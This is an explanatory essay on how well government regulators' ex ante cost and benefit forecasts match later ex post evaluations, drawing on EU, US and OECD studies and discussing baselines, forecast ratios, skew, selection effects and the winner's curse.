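# How Accurate Regulators' Predictions Are When Checked Against Later Evaluations

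## What regulators predict and how a prediction is checked

In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, put a very strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical strongly linked to liver cancer. The industry called the limit technically infeasible, but within a year of the final rule a substitute had appeared at a tiny fraction of the predicted cost (Harrington and Morgenstern, *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses*, 2004). OSHA regulated coke oven emissions in much the same way, but the necessary inventions never came and the industry needed relief from the rule. One case therefore cannot show how accurate regulators' predictions are in general.

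Governments in the EU and in other countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publish their predictions about a rule in an impact assessment. They write it before adopting the rule, and it sets out the expected costs, benefits and other possible effects. Each figure in it is an ex ante estimate, made before the rule takes effect. An ex post evaluation is a later study of the rule's actual effects. The forecast ratio is the ex ante estimate divided by the corresponding ex post figure. The forecast was too high if the ratio is above 1 and too low if it is below 1.

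Forecasts of the risks of artificial intelligence raise the same question. Developers of the most capable models predict before release how likely and how large a model's harms will be, and choose protective measures accordingly. Later events can show whether those predictions were accurate.

### What an impact assessment contains

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment* require officials preparing an EU law to link a problem and its causes to objectives and then to a range of options, which always includes changing nothing. Officials must also present the likely effects of each option and who would be affected. US agencies worked from a similar list in 2003, stating the need for the rule, discussing alternatives, assessing the costs and benefits of each, and explaining the choice.

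That option supplies the baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. Costs and benefits count only as differences from it. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox* (2025), a manual for its staff, gives the example of a rule that makes cars 10 percent more fuel-efficient to cut carbon dioxide. If today's emissions are 100 and people go on driving the same total distance, the rule brings emissions down to about 90. If the distance grows by 20 percent, emissions would reach 120 without the rule and about 108 with it. The rule achieves more in the second case (12 points instead of 10), but an analyst who compared 108 with today's 100 would think it had made things worse.

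The baseline is therefore itself a forecast. Officials have to account for the laws already in force, economic growth, ageing, new technology and sometimes Commission proposals that the EU's legislators have not yet passed. A war that drives up fuel prices can make the baseline wrong even if nobody misjudged the rule's effects.

Compliance cost is the time and money that firms, citizens and authorities spend to obey a rule. The European Commission divides it into charges (fees, levies and taxes), administrative costs (roughly, paperwork) and adjustment costs, which arise when a firm has to change what it does. If an air-quality rule makes a factory keep a register of its emissions and install new filters, the register is an administrative cost and the filters are an adjustment cost. The Commission counts inspections and court cases separately, as enforcement costs.

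When officials estimate these costs, they assume a "normally efficient" business, one that handles the task neither better nor worse than could reasonably be expected. They also subtract the cost of anything the business would have done anyway. For example, most firms would keep accounts even if no law required it. A later survey of what firms spent will include inefficient firms and probably some of the bookkeeping they would have done anyway, so its total can be higher than the forecast even if the forecast correctly estimated what it was meant to. The European Commission also warns its staff that, without reliable data or robust assumptions, such totals only indicate how the options compare in size, so a figure good enough to rank two options may still look like a poor prediction of euros spent.

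Benefits are harder to quantify than costs, and when an analysis gives no figure for them, a later study has little to compare. They tend to arrive later than costs and reach a larger, less clearly defined group of people, and many of them (better health, cleaner water, the protection of fundamental rights) have no market price. Harrington and Morgenstern cite a review by the economist Robert Hahn and colleagues of 48 US impact analyses from 1996 to 1999. Ninety percent put a money value on costs, 50 percent put one on benefits, and 29 percent calculated the net benefit.

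A rule's side effects are those outside its stated purpose, and they often fall on people it does not address. An industry may pass its costs on to customers through higher prices, or firms may switch to a substitute with problems of its own. Side effects can also be beneficial. When US analysts studied the removal of lead from petrol, they found that the money value of lower blood pressure was much greater than that of the other benefits of reduced exposure, and the government tightened the rule as a result. Analysts of a US rule on waste water from chemical plants noticed a possible harm that earlier analyses had overlooked, which was that organic chemicals might evaporate into the air instead of running into rivers.

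### Where the practice comes from

The United States was the first country to make such analyses a formal requirement. On 17 February 1981, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12291, which required federal agencies to assess the benefits and costs of every "major" rule, and of alternatives to it, before proposing the rule. A rule counted as major mainly if it was expected to cost more than $100 million a year. Earlier agency studies had covered the effects of rules on inflation, jobs and company profits but had not compared benefits with costs. The order also assigned a unit in the president's budget office to review the analyses. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993, keeping the requirement but softening the test so that benefits had to "justify" costs rather than "outweigh" them. Harrington and Morgenstern attribute the requirement partly to presidents wanting to slow the detailed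 rules that Congress, controlled by the other party, kept instructing agencies to write.

The EU followed two decades later, starting its "Better Regulation" agenda in 2002, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law. The Commission writes the assessments, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks their quality. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) promised in a 2003 agreement, revised in 2016, to examine these assessments and to write their own if they significantly changed a proposal.

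The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Regulatory Policy and Governance* (2012) is the reference text for OECD countries as a group. Its fourth principle is that governments should build impact assessment into the early stages of making a rule. Its fifth is that they should systematically review significant existing rules against clear goals and consider their costs and benefits. In later guidance, the OECD compares rules to assets that may lose value over time and need upkeep.

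In April 2026, the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) announced another change in EU practice. Impact assessments are to be shorter and concentrate on a proposal's key effects, and more proposals are to have one. Even the most urgent proposals are to have a document that defines the problem, explains the approach to it, and assesses the key effects, including a cost-benefit analysis. The Commission may publish this document up to three months after adopting the proposal. The critic on Verfassungsblog thinks this lowers the standard to fit a practice of cutting assessments short. The minimum would still help anyone who wants to check predictions, since some of the Commission's recent urgent proposals had no impact assessment.

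### What an ex post evaluation adds

Smismans (2015), in *Policy Evaluation in the EU*, describes five questions that the Commission wants every evaluation to answer: whether the effects matched the objectives, whether the costs were justified, whether the objectives still fit the EU's needs, whether the measure is consistent with others, and whether EU action added anything that member states could not have achieved alone. None of these is quite the same as asking whether the forecast was right, since a rule can meet its objective at twice the predicted cost.

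Whether an evaluation tests the prediction depends on what the evaluator compares the outcome with. The European Commission lets its evaluators choose between the situation before the rule, the no-change scenario from the impact assessment, and the outcome that the assessment expected from the chosen option. Only a comparison with the last directly tests the prediction. A comparison with the first invites the mistake in the car example.

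The rule that takes effect may also differ from the one that the government assessed. Parliament and the Council may rewrite a proposal heavily, and the European Commission complains that in practice they do not assess their own amendments, and that the Council never has. Exemptions can have the same effect. When Sweden banned certain chlorinated solvents, the industry threatened to close plants and move abroad, and a later study by the economist Thomas Sterner found that virtually no plant shut down. But plants that accounted for a third of all output had obtained exemptions, so the industry faced a milder ban than the one it had warned about.

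### Two factors, and how their errors combine

Regulators make most cost forecasts by multiplying a unit cost by the number of cases. For paperwork, the European Commission calculates the unit cost as an hourly rate times the hours a task takes, and the number of cases as the number of businesses times how often each must do the task. Officials then subtract the cost of any old duties that the new rule removes.

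In this invented example, a rule requires firms to file a yearly report. The ministry expects 100,000 firms to spend 30 hours each, at €40 an hour. In both outcomes below, each firm takes 24 hours, so the ministry's estimated cost per firm was 25 percent too high. The outcomes differ only in how many firms the rule turns out to cover.

| | Cost per firm | Firms | Total cost | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
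| Forecast | €1,200 | 100,000 | €120.0 million | |
| Outcome A | €960 | 80,000 | €76.8 million | 1.56 |
| Outcome B | €960 | 125,000 | €120.0 million | 1.00 |

In outcome A, both factors were 25 percent too high, so the total was about 56 percent too high (1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.56). In outcome B, the ministry overestimated the hours and underestimated the number of firms, but the errors cancelled and the total was exactly right. Someone who checked only the total would call B a perfect forecast and have no reason to expect errors the next time the ministry used the same method.

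Comparisons of real rules show why the factors should be checked separately. With a colleague, Harrington and Morgenstern collected the few cases they could find in which both an earlier and a later study had covered a rule's costs and effects. Total costs tended to be lower than forecast, as defenders of regulation usually maintain. But the rules also reduced pollution and risk less than regulators expected, and where the economists could calculate a cost per unit of reduction, the forecasts showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low. Total costs were lower mainly because the rules were not fully implemented, so the lower totals don't show that the rules did better than expected.

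### Bias and spread

A forecaster can be wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and spread is how widely individual errors scatter around their average.

Suppose one ministry overestimates the cost of each of its four rules by exactly 20 percent. Another is 50 percent too high on one rule, 50 percent too low on the next, then 30 percent too high and 30 percent too low. The first ministry's forecasts have a bias but no spread, so anyone who knows the bias can divide them by 1.2 and get the right answer. The second ministry's forecasts have no bias, since the errors average to zero, but they are close to useless for any single rule. If the rules are of similar size, though, the second ministry predicts their total cost better, because its errors cancel in the sum while the first ministry's add up. Harrington and Morgenstern's finding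 of no bias in unit costs therefore leaves open how far off the individual forecasts were.

### The later figure is an estimate too

The ex post figure is also an estimate. Evaluators can observe what happened under the rule, but they have to model the baseline, which is what would have happened without it, just as the forecasters did. Harrington and Morgenstern give the example of electronic fuel injection, which spread from a few high-performance cars to the whole US industry in the 1980s. Clean-air rules may have caused that, but so may the fuel-economy rules of the same period or competition between carmakers. Analysts were still arguing about the cause when the two economists wrote, and how much the clean-air rules cost depends on the answer.

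Costs are harder to check than pollution readings. Firms often keep their spending confidential, and one piece of equipment may serve two rules as well as the firm's own production. Spending is also an imperfect measure of cost, since some spending is not a cost and a factory that gives up land it already owns bears a cost without spending anything. Official follow-up helps with some of these problems. In Germany, for example, statisticians repeat the cost calculation after a rule has taken effect. But this does not show what would have happened without the rule.

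Harrington and Morgenstern advise planning the evaluation before the rule starts and taking the data and model for the baseline from the impact assessment. That would make later checks cheaper and better, but an evaluator who uses the assessment's baseline also inherits its mistakes. If both studies assume that firms would never have bought the required equipment on their own, their results will agree even if that assumption is wrong.

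Neither the forecast nor the later figure is exact, so researchers need to allow some error before they call a forecast wrong. Studies often count a forecast as accurate if it falls within 25 percent of the later figure, that is, if the forecast ratio is between 0.75 and 1.25. This threshold is a convention, and it is slightly more lenient toward low forecasts than high ones. A forecast of €100 million counts as accurate if the rule costs €130 million, 30 percent more than forecast, because the ratio is 0.77. It counts as inaccurate if the rule costs €79 million, 21 percent less than forecast, because the ratio is 1.27.

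The choice of baseline alone can also change whether a prediction counts as accurate. Suppose a ministry predicts €120 million and firms later report spending €100 million on the required work. The ratio is 1.2, and the prediction counts as accurate. If the evaluator then decides that firms would have done a quarter of that work without the rule, the cost attributed to the rule falls to €75 million and the ratio rises to 1.6. The prediction now counts as a miss, although firms' spending has not changed.

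## How often predictions are checked

Evaluators in the EU have rarely compared the predicted effects of laws with their outcomes. The Commission describes its lawmaking as a cycle in which officials predict a law's effects in an impact assessment, evaluators later verify the predictions, and officials who want to revise the law start from the evaluation. In *Towards a Regulatory Cycle?*, van Golen and van Voorst (2016) tested whether this happens, using 309 ex post evaluations of EU laws from 2000 to 2014 and 225 impact assessments from 2003 to 2014 for proposals to update existing law. Evaluators had used an impact assessment in ten of the 309 evaluations (3 percent), and officials had used an evaluation in 33 of the 225 impact assessments (15 percent).

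There were probably no more than ten real checks, because an evaluator can use an impact assessment without testing its figures, for example by borrowing its description of the problem. But many of the evaluators had no forecast to check, because the Commission started its impact assessments only in the early 2000s and evaluations come years after a law is passed. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) reports, for example, that the EU's 2002 directive on environmental noise had no impact assessment, so its evaluators took as their baseline the first noise maps that member states made under the directive.

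Van Golen and van Voorst expected that whether officials and evaluators used each other's work would depend on its timing, quality and focus. They estimated that an ordinary regression would need about fifty positive cases, which was more than they had, so they used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. This method for small samples scores how far each case meets each condition, then looks for conditions that accompany the outcome. They found that timing was a necessary condition for officials to use an evaluation in an impact assessment. The evaluation has to be ready before work on the impact assessment starts, although being ready does not guarantee that anyone will use it.

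This explains the 33 cases better than the ten. Officials finish an impact assessment before the law exists, so an evaluator who ignores it years later cannot be doing so because it arrived too late.

### Most laws go without an evaluation

*Closing the regulatory cycle?* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) examined how many EU laws the Commission evaluates, and how well. By the end of 2012, the Commission had evaluated 33 percent of the major regulations and directives from 2000 to 2002, according to a summary of the study's figures in *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (Van Voorst, 2015). Most of these laws were at least ten years old by then.

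The researchers also examined 216 evaluations that the Commission published between 2000 and 2012. Of these, 52 percent covered the law's effects on society. The rest covered only the process, such as whether member states had written a directive into national law and were enforcing it, so they cannot be used to check a cost forecast. Most of the process evaluations were brief reports to Parliament and the Council. If the 52 percent also applied to evaluations of the laws of 2000 to 2002, the Commission had studied the effects of roughly one major law in six.

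The quality of the evaluations was uneven. Two thirds defined the problem clearly, and a similar share combined several research methods. But only 29 percent gave enough information for others to repeat the study, and 15 percent justified their choice of methods.

Mastenbroek and her colleagues found no clear upward trend in evaluation coverage in the last years they studied. The Commission mostly evaluated laws that required it to do so. The researchers point out that it may have reasons to avoid evaluations, since they can lead to repeal or to changes it does not want.

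### What evaluators have to work with

The Court of Auditors looked at a slightly later period, 2013 to 2016, and at four Commission departments, those for the environment, industry, home affairs and health. It found 133 reviews of 105 laws. Only 49 of the reviews were full evaluations, including nine "fitness checks", which cover several related laws at once. Where a law set a deadline, the Commission missed it in 69 of 85 cases. The average delay was just over a year, and for full evaluations and fitness checks it was more than 16 months. Member states caused some of the delays by applying the law or reporting on it late. Given van Golen and van Voorst's findings on timing, delays this long can easily mean that officials start on the next proposal before the evaluation of the old law is ready.

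The auditors checked 80 completed reviews for data problems, and the writers acknowledged gaps or weaknesses in two thirds of them. Some of these gaps go back to the drafting of the law. Of 102 laws, 29 had no clause requiring member states to monitor how the law worked. Such clauses appeared in 24 of 27 environmental laws but only 11 of 26 laws from the industry department, so evaluators can probably check predictions about pollution more easily than predictions about product markets.

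An evaluator with good data still needs a figure to compare them with. Anglmayer, Capdevila Penalva and colleagues (2025), in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments*, reviewed 143 of the 203 impact assessments that the Commission published between December 2019 and November 2024. They work for the European Parliament's research service, which appraises these documents for members of Parliament. They judged how far officials had put numbers on the effects:

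| | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified | 42% | 26% |
| Partially quantified | 52% | 60% |
| Not quantified | 6% | 8% |
| Not possible to quantify | – | 6% |

The share with quantified costs rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 64 percent in 2023. During these years the Commission introduced "one in, one out", a policy of offsetting new administrative burdens by removing old ones, which requires measuring those burdens. Benefits were quantified less often than costs, as in the American analyses of the late 1990s.

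Nearly all of the 143 assessments included a plan for monitoring the law, and 85 percent included one for evaluating it, but these plans were often weak in the parts a later evaluator would need. Only 36 percent of the assessments stated operational objectives, meaning concrete things the law should deliver, and in 31 percent the proposed indicators only partly matched the objectives. Many forecasts also rely on studies that the Commission buys from consultants. The Parliament's researchers could find these studies in full for only 57 percent of the assessments, which makes it harder to work out later why a forecast was wrong.

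### "Evaluate first" and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

Since 2013 the Commission has been committed to the "evaluate first" principle, under which officials should evaluate an existing law before they write the impact assessment for its revision. The principle is not binding. Among 29 impact assessments from 2014 to 2016, the Court of Auditors found six that did not refer to any earlier review, for no apparent reason.

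One of the six concerned car emissions. In November 2013, a Commission fitness check acknowledged that the official test might not represent real driving, so that cars on the road emitted more than the legal limits. Two months later, the Commission published an impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions regulation without taking the warning into account. The "Dieselgate" scandal broke in September 2015, over diesel cars that passed the laboratory test but polluted far more on the road.

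Compliance has improved since then. Of the 143 newer assessments, 96 concerned revisions of existing law, and Anglmayer and colleagues found that officials had followed the principle in 84 of them. In a few cases, the researchers doubted that the evaluation was very useful. For example, a 2022 proposal on the environmental design of products relied on evaluations from 2012 and 2015.

Officials also increasingly write the evaluation and the new impact assessment in parallel, which the Commission calls "back to back". They did so for 29 of the 143. This saves time, but the Court of Auditors warns that the evaluation may lose its independence and may not be ready when officials need it. In both of the completed cases it examined, timing had made the evaluation less useful. The same officials may also be judging the old forecast while arguing for a new law. Gibson and Kenche (2023) count only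 eight standalone evaluations in 2022, compared with 70 impact assessments, in *Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, a paper for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank.

Even full compliance with the "evaluate first" principle would not ensure that forecasts are checked, because an evaluation can satisfy it without mentioning the original estimates. Gibson and Kenche quote a study for the European Parliament which concluded that evaluators do not quantify effects systematically enough for the Commission to verify the estimates in its impact assessments.

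The Regulatory Scrutiny Board has controlled quality inside the Commission since 2015. It examines every draft impact assessment and the major evaluations, but it did not cover lighter reviews when the Court of Auditors reported. The Board judges the evidence and reasoning, and leaves a proposal's political aims to the Commissioners. If its opinion on a draft is negative, officials have to revise the draft and resubmit it.

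The Board rejected 61 of the 143 drafts at first submission, which suggests it is willing to criticise, but it has no veto. It rejected five drafts twice, and the Commission went ahead with all five proposals, in one case after the Board had approved a third version.

The Board also found that the quality of evaluations reached an all-time low in 2024, according to *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025), an article by Regelrådet, Sweden's better regulation council. Many evaluators relied too heavily on opinions from small groups of stakeholders who had volunteered. Such opinions can show that firms find a rule burdensome, but not whether it cost what the Commission predicted.

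The simplification drive of 2025 and 2026 made it harder to apply the "evaluate first" principle and harder for the Board to scrutinise proposals. In 2025, Bruegel reports, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced new measures to simplify EU law and cut administrative burdens. Some urgent proposals came without an impact assessment, so the Board had no draft to examine and there was no assessment to which the principle could apply.

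Under the Commission's April 2026 plan, urgent proposals must have a short analysis. This only partly solves the problem, because the analysis may come out after adoption, whereas the Board normally gives its opinion before. *Speed Over Substance* (2026), a paper by the think-tank network EPICENTER, reports that the plan also promises a "regulatory deep cleaning" and faster enforcement, and counts inadequate impact assessments among the causes of poor EU law. Shorter assessments may also leave later evaluators with fewer figures to check.

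### Other OECD countries

The EU is ahead of most national governments in reviewing laws after adoption. Researchers working for the Court of Auditors found that only 14 of the 32 countries they studied had a system for doing this, with clear responsibilities and guidelines.

The OECD published newer figures in 2025 from a survey of its 38 members. Seven require periodic ex post evaluation of all primary laws (those passed by parliament), four require it for all major ones, 13 for some, and 14 have no requirement. The average score for the quality of countries' evaluation systems, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 0.89 in 2014 to 1.34 in 2024. Governments improved their methods and transparency somewhat but barely extended requirements to evaluate.

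According to an earlier OECD survey, from 2023, officials in 21 of the 38 countries do not assess whether a rule achieves its objectives when they evaluate it. Comparing the result with the original forecast is harder, so the number of governments that do this regularly is probably well below 17.

UK government departments often fail to review regulations on time, even when the law requires it. When ministers make a regulation under powers that Parliament has given them, they must either include a review clause or publish a statement explaining why a review would not be appropriate. The main test is whether the rule's expected effect on business exceeds £5 million a year. If there is a review clause, the department responsible normally has five years to publish a "post-implementation review", and an independent committee checks the quality of its evidence. Gibson and Kenche report that departments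 complete less than 40 percent of these reviews on time. In 2023, the National Audit Office found a backlog of 63 reviews in the environment department alone. The Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog, found that 82 percent of environmental regulations had no published review, though some reviews may not yet have been due.

Gibson and Kenche think ministers gain little from reviews and worry about exposing past failures. Australia does better with a narrower duty, and departments there complete close to 100 percent of the required reviews. An Australian office regularly publishes lists of completed and outstanding reviews, and gets the prime minister to press ministers who are late.

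### Which rules get checked

Few rules have been checked, and those that have are unlikely to be typical. In the EU, whether a law is evaluated depends mostly on whether lawmakers wrote a review clause into it. This matters less for recent laws, because 32 of the 34 that the Court of Auditors examined from 2014 to 2016 had one. Elsewhere, the OECD warns that governments without a systematic approach may choose which rules to review for political reasons or after something has gone wrong. Australia completes a high share of its required reviews, but the reviewed rules are still not typical, because the requirement covers rules with large effects and those whose impact assessment was missing or inadequate.

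How often predictions are checked also depends on the type of effect. According to the OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2022* (2022), EU member states most often evaluate administrative burdens and competition, so there are more checks of paperwork costs than of health or environmental benefits. Evaluators' choices also depend on where data are available. When member states were late in applying the noise directive, its evaluators changed the criteria for their case studies to account for which places had data.

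Governments that review a rule because it failed will tend to find bad forecasts, while officials who avoid embarrassing reviews will leave some of the worst forecasts unchecked. The average error among checked rules may therefore be higher or lower than among unchecked ones, and the counts of documents can't show which.

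## What average errors can and cannot show

Few rules get checked, but the results lean toward overestimated costs. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviewed ten surveys, each of which compared forecast and later costs for several rules. In every survey, overestimates outnumbered underestimates. The average ratio of forecast to later cost was usually above 1, often well above it. Many commentators conclude that regulators systematically overestimate costs, mainly because they ignore the cheaper methods that firms invent once they have to comply.

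If that were right, officials could scale their cost forecasts down, and more proposed rules would pass a cost-benefit test. Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), thought this was premature, because an unbiased forecaster would produce both patterns too. Two of the ten surveys also covered mainly forecasts by industry, which has an obvious reason to exaggerate costs.

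### Why most forecasts can be too high without bias

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson 1999), an early version of one of the ten surveys, states the assumption behind the usual reading, which is that unbiased regulators would underestimate costs as often as they overestimate them. That holds only if costs are spread evenly around the forecast. A forecast is unbiased if it equals the mean of the possible costs, and more than half of those costs can be below the mean.

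Suppose a ministry forecasts a cost of €100 million for each of four rules. Three of them cost €80 million and the fourth costs €160 million. The ministry predicted the total exactly, at €400 million, yet it overestimated three of the four rules, and the mean forecast ratio is about 1.09. (The count also depends on the threshold. Under the 25 percent convention, the three ratios of 1.25 just pass as accurate, and the only miss is an underestimate.)

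Simpson gave several reasons to expect real costs to look like this, with many outcomes somewhat below the mean and a few far above it. One is the practice of multiplying unit cost by quantity. Suppose a rule will cost each firm either €10 or €30 and will cover either 100,000 or 300,000 firms, with all four combinations equally likely. The best forecast is €20 times 200,000 firms, or €4 million. The possible totals are €1 million, €3 million, €3 million and €9 million. Their mean is €4 million, so the forecast is unbiased, but it will be too high in three cases out of four. Neither factor is lopsided by itself, but multiplying them makes the total lopsided because the largest total requires both to be high at once.

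He made the same point by multiplying two factors that can each fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About 60 percent of the products lie below their mean. He got almost the same share from a standard economic model of a firm that has to cut its emissions, in which output prices, input prices and technology are multiplied together. Innovation may add to the effect, because firms usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally find none, which makes the rule extremely expensive. OSHA's limits on vinyl chloride and coke ovens are examples of these two outcomes.

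All of these are reasons to expect skewed costs, but nobody can measure the skew directly, because each rule has only one forecast and one outcome. If 60 percent of possible costs lie below the mean, an unbiased regulator will overestimate about three rules in five. If overestimates outnumber underestimates several times over, the skew must be much stronger than that, or there must be some real bias.

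### Why the average ratio exceeds 1

The average forecast ratio has a separate defect. It can suggest a bias even when over- and underestimates balance. Suppose a ministry forecasts €100 million for a rule that costs €50 million, and €50 million for a rule that costs €100 million. The forecast ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, as if the forecasts were 25 percent too high. Dividing costs by forecasts instead gives 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, as if costs came in 25 percent above forecast. The two averages imply opposite errors, although forecasts and costs both total €150 million.

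The cause is that the ratio of forecast to actual cost can rise any distance above 1 but cannot fall below 0. Simpson gave the example of a rule that is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 is right on average, but the ratio will be either 2 or ⅔, which averages 1⅓. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality. A forecast of 75 would make the ratio average 1, but it would underestimate the cost by a quarter on average. Officials whose forecasts were already right on average would make them worse by lowering them until the ratio averaged 1.

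The geometric mean removes the contradiction. For two ratios, it is the square root of their product. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 give 1 whether the forecast or the actual cost goes on top, because forecasting twice the cost and forecasting half the cost count as equal and opposite errors. The geometric mean still does not test whether total forecast costs match total actual costs. In the example of a rule that costs 50 or 150, it is about 1.15 even though the forecast is unbiased. Dividing the total forecast by the total cost is a better test, though a few expensive rules can dominate the result.

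Costs near zero cause the most trouble, because the ratio explodes as the later cost shrinks. Some rules may even have saved firms money by pushing them to find better processes, and a negative cost makes the ratio meaningless. One of the 18 pairs of forecast and later costs that Simpson collected comes close to this. OSHA forecast a cost of $224 million for its 1978 limit on workers' exposure to lead, and the later figure was $20 million, a ratio of 11.2. Here is what different averages make of the 18 pairs, with and without the lead rule:

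| Measure | All 18 rules | Without the lead rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast ratio | 1.94 | 1.40 |
| Mean of the inverse ratios | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Median forecast ratio | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| Geometric mean | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| Total forecast divided by total later cost | 1.17 | 1.16 |

Judged by the mean ratio alone, regulators forecast almost twice the true cost. The other measures suggest a much smaller tendency to overestimate, except the mean of the inverse ratios, by which costs came in 11 percent above forecast. The geometric mean of 1.27 is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to about 2. With errors this scattered, 18 rules are too few to show whether the forecasts were biased in either direction.

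### Simpson's own test

Simpson proposed a test that avoids ratios. If forecasts are unbiased, a rule's later cost should equal its forecast plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the forecast's size. On a graph of later costs against forecasts, the rules should then scatter around a line that starts at zero and has a slope of 1. The line he fitted to the 18 pairs had a slope of 0.95 and started slightly below zero. Given the standard errors (0.08 for the slope), chance could explain both differences, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

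This is weaker support for regulators than it may sound, because a slope of 0.8, where later costs rise by only 80 cents for each extra dollar of forecast, would have passed the same test. Simpson cautioned in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), that failing to reject a hypothesis with limited and noisy data is not a strong argument for accepting it.

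The sample is also lopsided. Eight of the 18 pairs come from one Dutch environmental plan of 1988, whose forecasts were unusually accurate, totaling only 13 percent more than the later cost. These eight account for 87 percent of all the money forecast in the sample, and a line fitted to amounts of money mostly follows the largest amounts. For the other ten rules, six of them American, the forecasts total about 52 percent more than the later costs. Simpson repeated the regression with weights, because errors are probably larger for costlier rules, and reached the same conclusion. But he had only one EPA rule with usable totals for both forecast and outcome, and much of this debate is about the EPA.

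Simpson's more important finding was that individual forecasts missed badly in both directions, with ratios from about 0.2 to 11.2. He thought their main problem might be inaccuracy rather than bias.

### How selection distorts the average

The examples so far have assumed that the checked rules are a fair sample of all the rules that regulators analysed. But governments adopt some rules partly because their forecasts look good. Suppose a ministry considers three rules. Each would bring benefits of €100 million and cost €110 million, so none is worth adopting. The ministry gets the costs right and forecasts benefits of €80 million, €100 million and €120 million. Only the last forecast exceeds the cost, so the government adopts only that rule. An evaluator later finds that the ministry overestimated the rule's benefits by 20 percent and may well accuse it of exaggerating, even though its three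 forecasts were correct on average.

Economists call this the winner's curse, which Harrington and colleagues describe in public building projects. Planners choose components partly by estimated cost, so the finished project tends to contain those whose costs they underestimated, even if every estimate was honest. Harrington and colleagues saw no reason in principle why rules should be exempt. But the effect is weaker when the forecast has less influence on the decision, and it disappears if the government would have adopted the rule regardless of the forecast.

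With rules, the winner's curse should lead to overestimated benefits and underestimated costs. *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), a report to Congress by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), found that agencies overestimated benefits more often than they overestimated costs. OMB thought this fitted the theory that organisations produce information favourable to their own actions. But adopting rules on the basis of forecasts could produce the same pattern without any exaggeration. This selection cannot explain why most surveys find overestimated costs, because it would tend to make costs underestimated. If anything, forecasts for all proposals, including those that governments dropped, may overestimate costs by more than the forecasts for adopted rules do.

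Evaluators rarely learn anything about rules that never took effect. OSHA's November 2000 ergonomics rule, which aimed to reduce muscle and joint injuries, is a partial exception. OSHA expected the number of these injuries to fall from about 647,000 to 517,000 after ten years of compliance. Congress overturned the rule before it took effect, and by 2003 the number had fallen to about 435,000 without it. OMB called this strongly suggestive evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive. That goes too far, since nobody knows how the rule would have affected the number of injuries. But if the rule had survived, anyone comparing injuries before and after it would have credited it with a fall that would have happened without it.

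Researchers then choose which of the adopted rules to study, and they tend to choose rules that have data. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts, some of whom were sure that detailed evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers couldn't find any for several of them. Eight of the 25 rules they studied used economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits, although such rules are a tiny share of all regulation. Permits have market prices, which make later costs easier to find, and economists are particularly interested in how such rules perform. Agencies had overestimated the costs of at least seven of the eight, and the researchers worried that they had inadvertently picked rules especially prone to overestimation.

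OMB's 47 rules were less than a tenth of the major rules of the period, and its officials saw no clear reason why researchers had studied these and not others. None came from the Interior Department, a large regulator. Thirteen of the EPA's 18 rules restricted pesticides, because one researcher had studied those systematically. A ban achieves its predicted reduction almost by definition, so the benefit forecasts for nearly all of these rules count as accurate. Cost overestimates outnumbered underestimates by 16 to 12, but excluding one study of household appliances makes the count 12 to 12.

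Researchers' choices can also make forecasts look better than they are. Simpson suspected that officials had taken more care analysing rules with good before-and-after figures than analysing other rules.

The surveys also share many of their rules, so ten surveys that agree are much weaker evidence than ten independent studies would be. OMB's set, for example, includes 15 of the 28 rules in the later, published version of the survey by Harrington and colleagues. Comparisons within a survey may not be independent either. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) presents 34 comparisons from nine case studies, and those within one case study may well share a baseline and its mistakes.

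### What a sound test needs

A sound test covers every rule in some class, such as all major rules of a given decade, or a random sample that the evaluator draws before knowing how the forecasts turned out. This would require data on rules that nobody currently finds interesting. Harrington (2005), reviewing a draft of OMB's report, suggested that every major rule should require the agency to set up data collection for a later study, and that Congress could earmark money for the studies because agencies have little incentive to do them. Even a test of every adopted rule would still be subject to the winner's curse, so it would measure the accuracy of forecasts for adopted rules, not of forecasting in general.

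The evaluator must also decide in advance which forecast to check. US analysts estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in 1986 and again in 1988. The first estimate was generally too high and the second was about right. Harrington and colleagues used the first because it had influenced the American decision to sign the international treaty, so they recorded an overestimate. OMB used the second and recorded an accurate forecast. Both choices are defensible, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing the outcome can pick the forecast that gives the result they prefer. Some forecasts are also deliberate upper limits, and Harrington pointed out that actual costs below those limits are unsurprising.

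The forecast and the later figure must measure the same thing. Harrington and colleagues imagined a rule that was expected to make 100 plants spend $200,000 each to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25. In their example, the rule actually covers 200 plants, and each spends $100,000 to cut its emissions from 50 units a day to 25. The forecast of total cost was exactly right, at $20 million. The forecast of cost per plant was double the actual cost. The forecast of cost per unit of pollution was a third too low, because the rule removed 5,000 units a day instead of 7,500. Someone who reports only one of these comparisons could therefore present the forecast as accurate, too high or too low.

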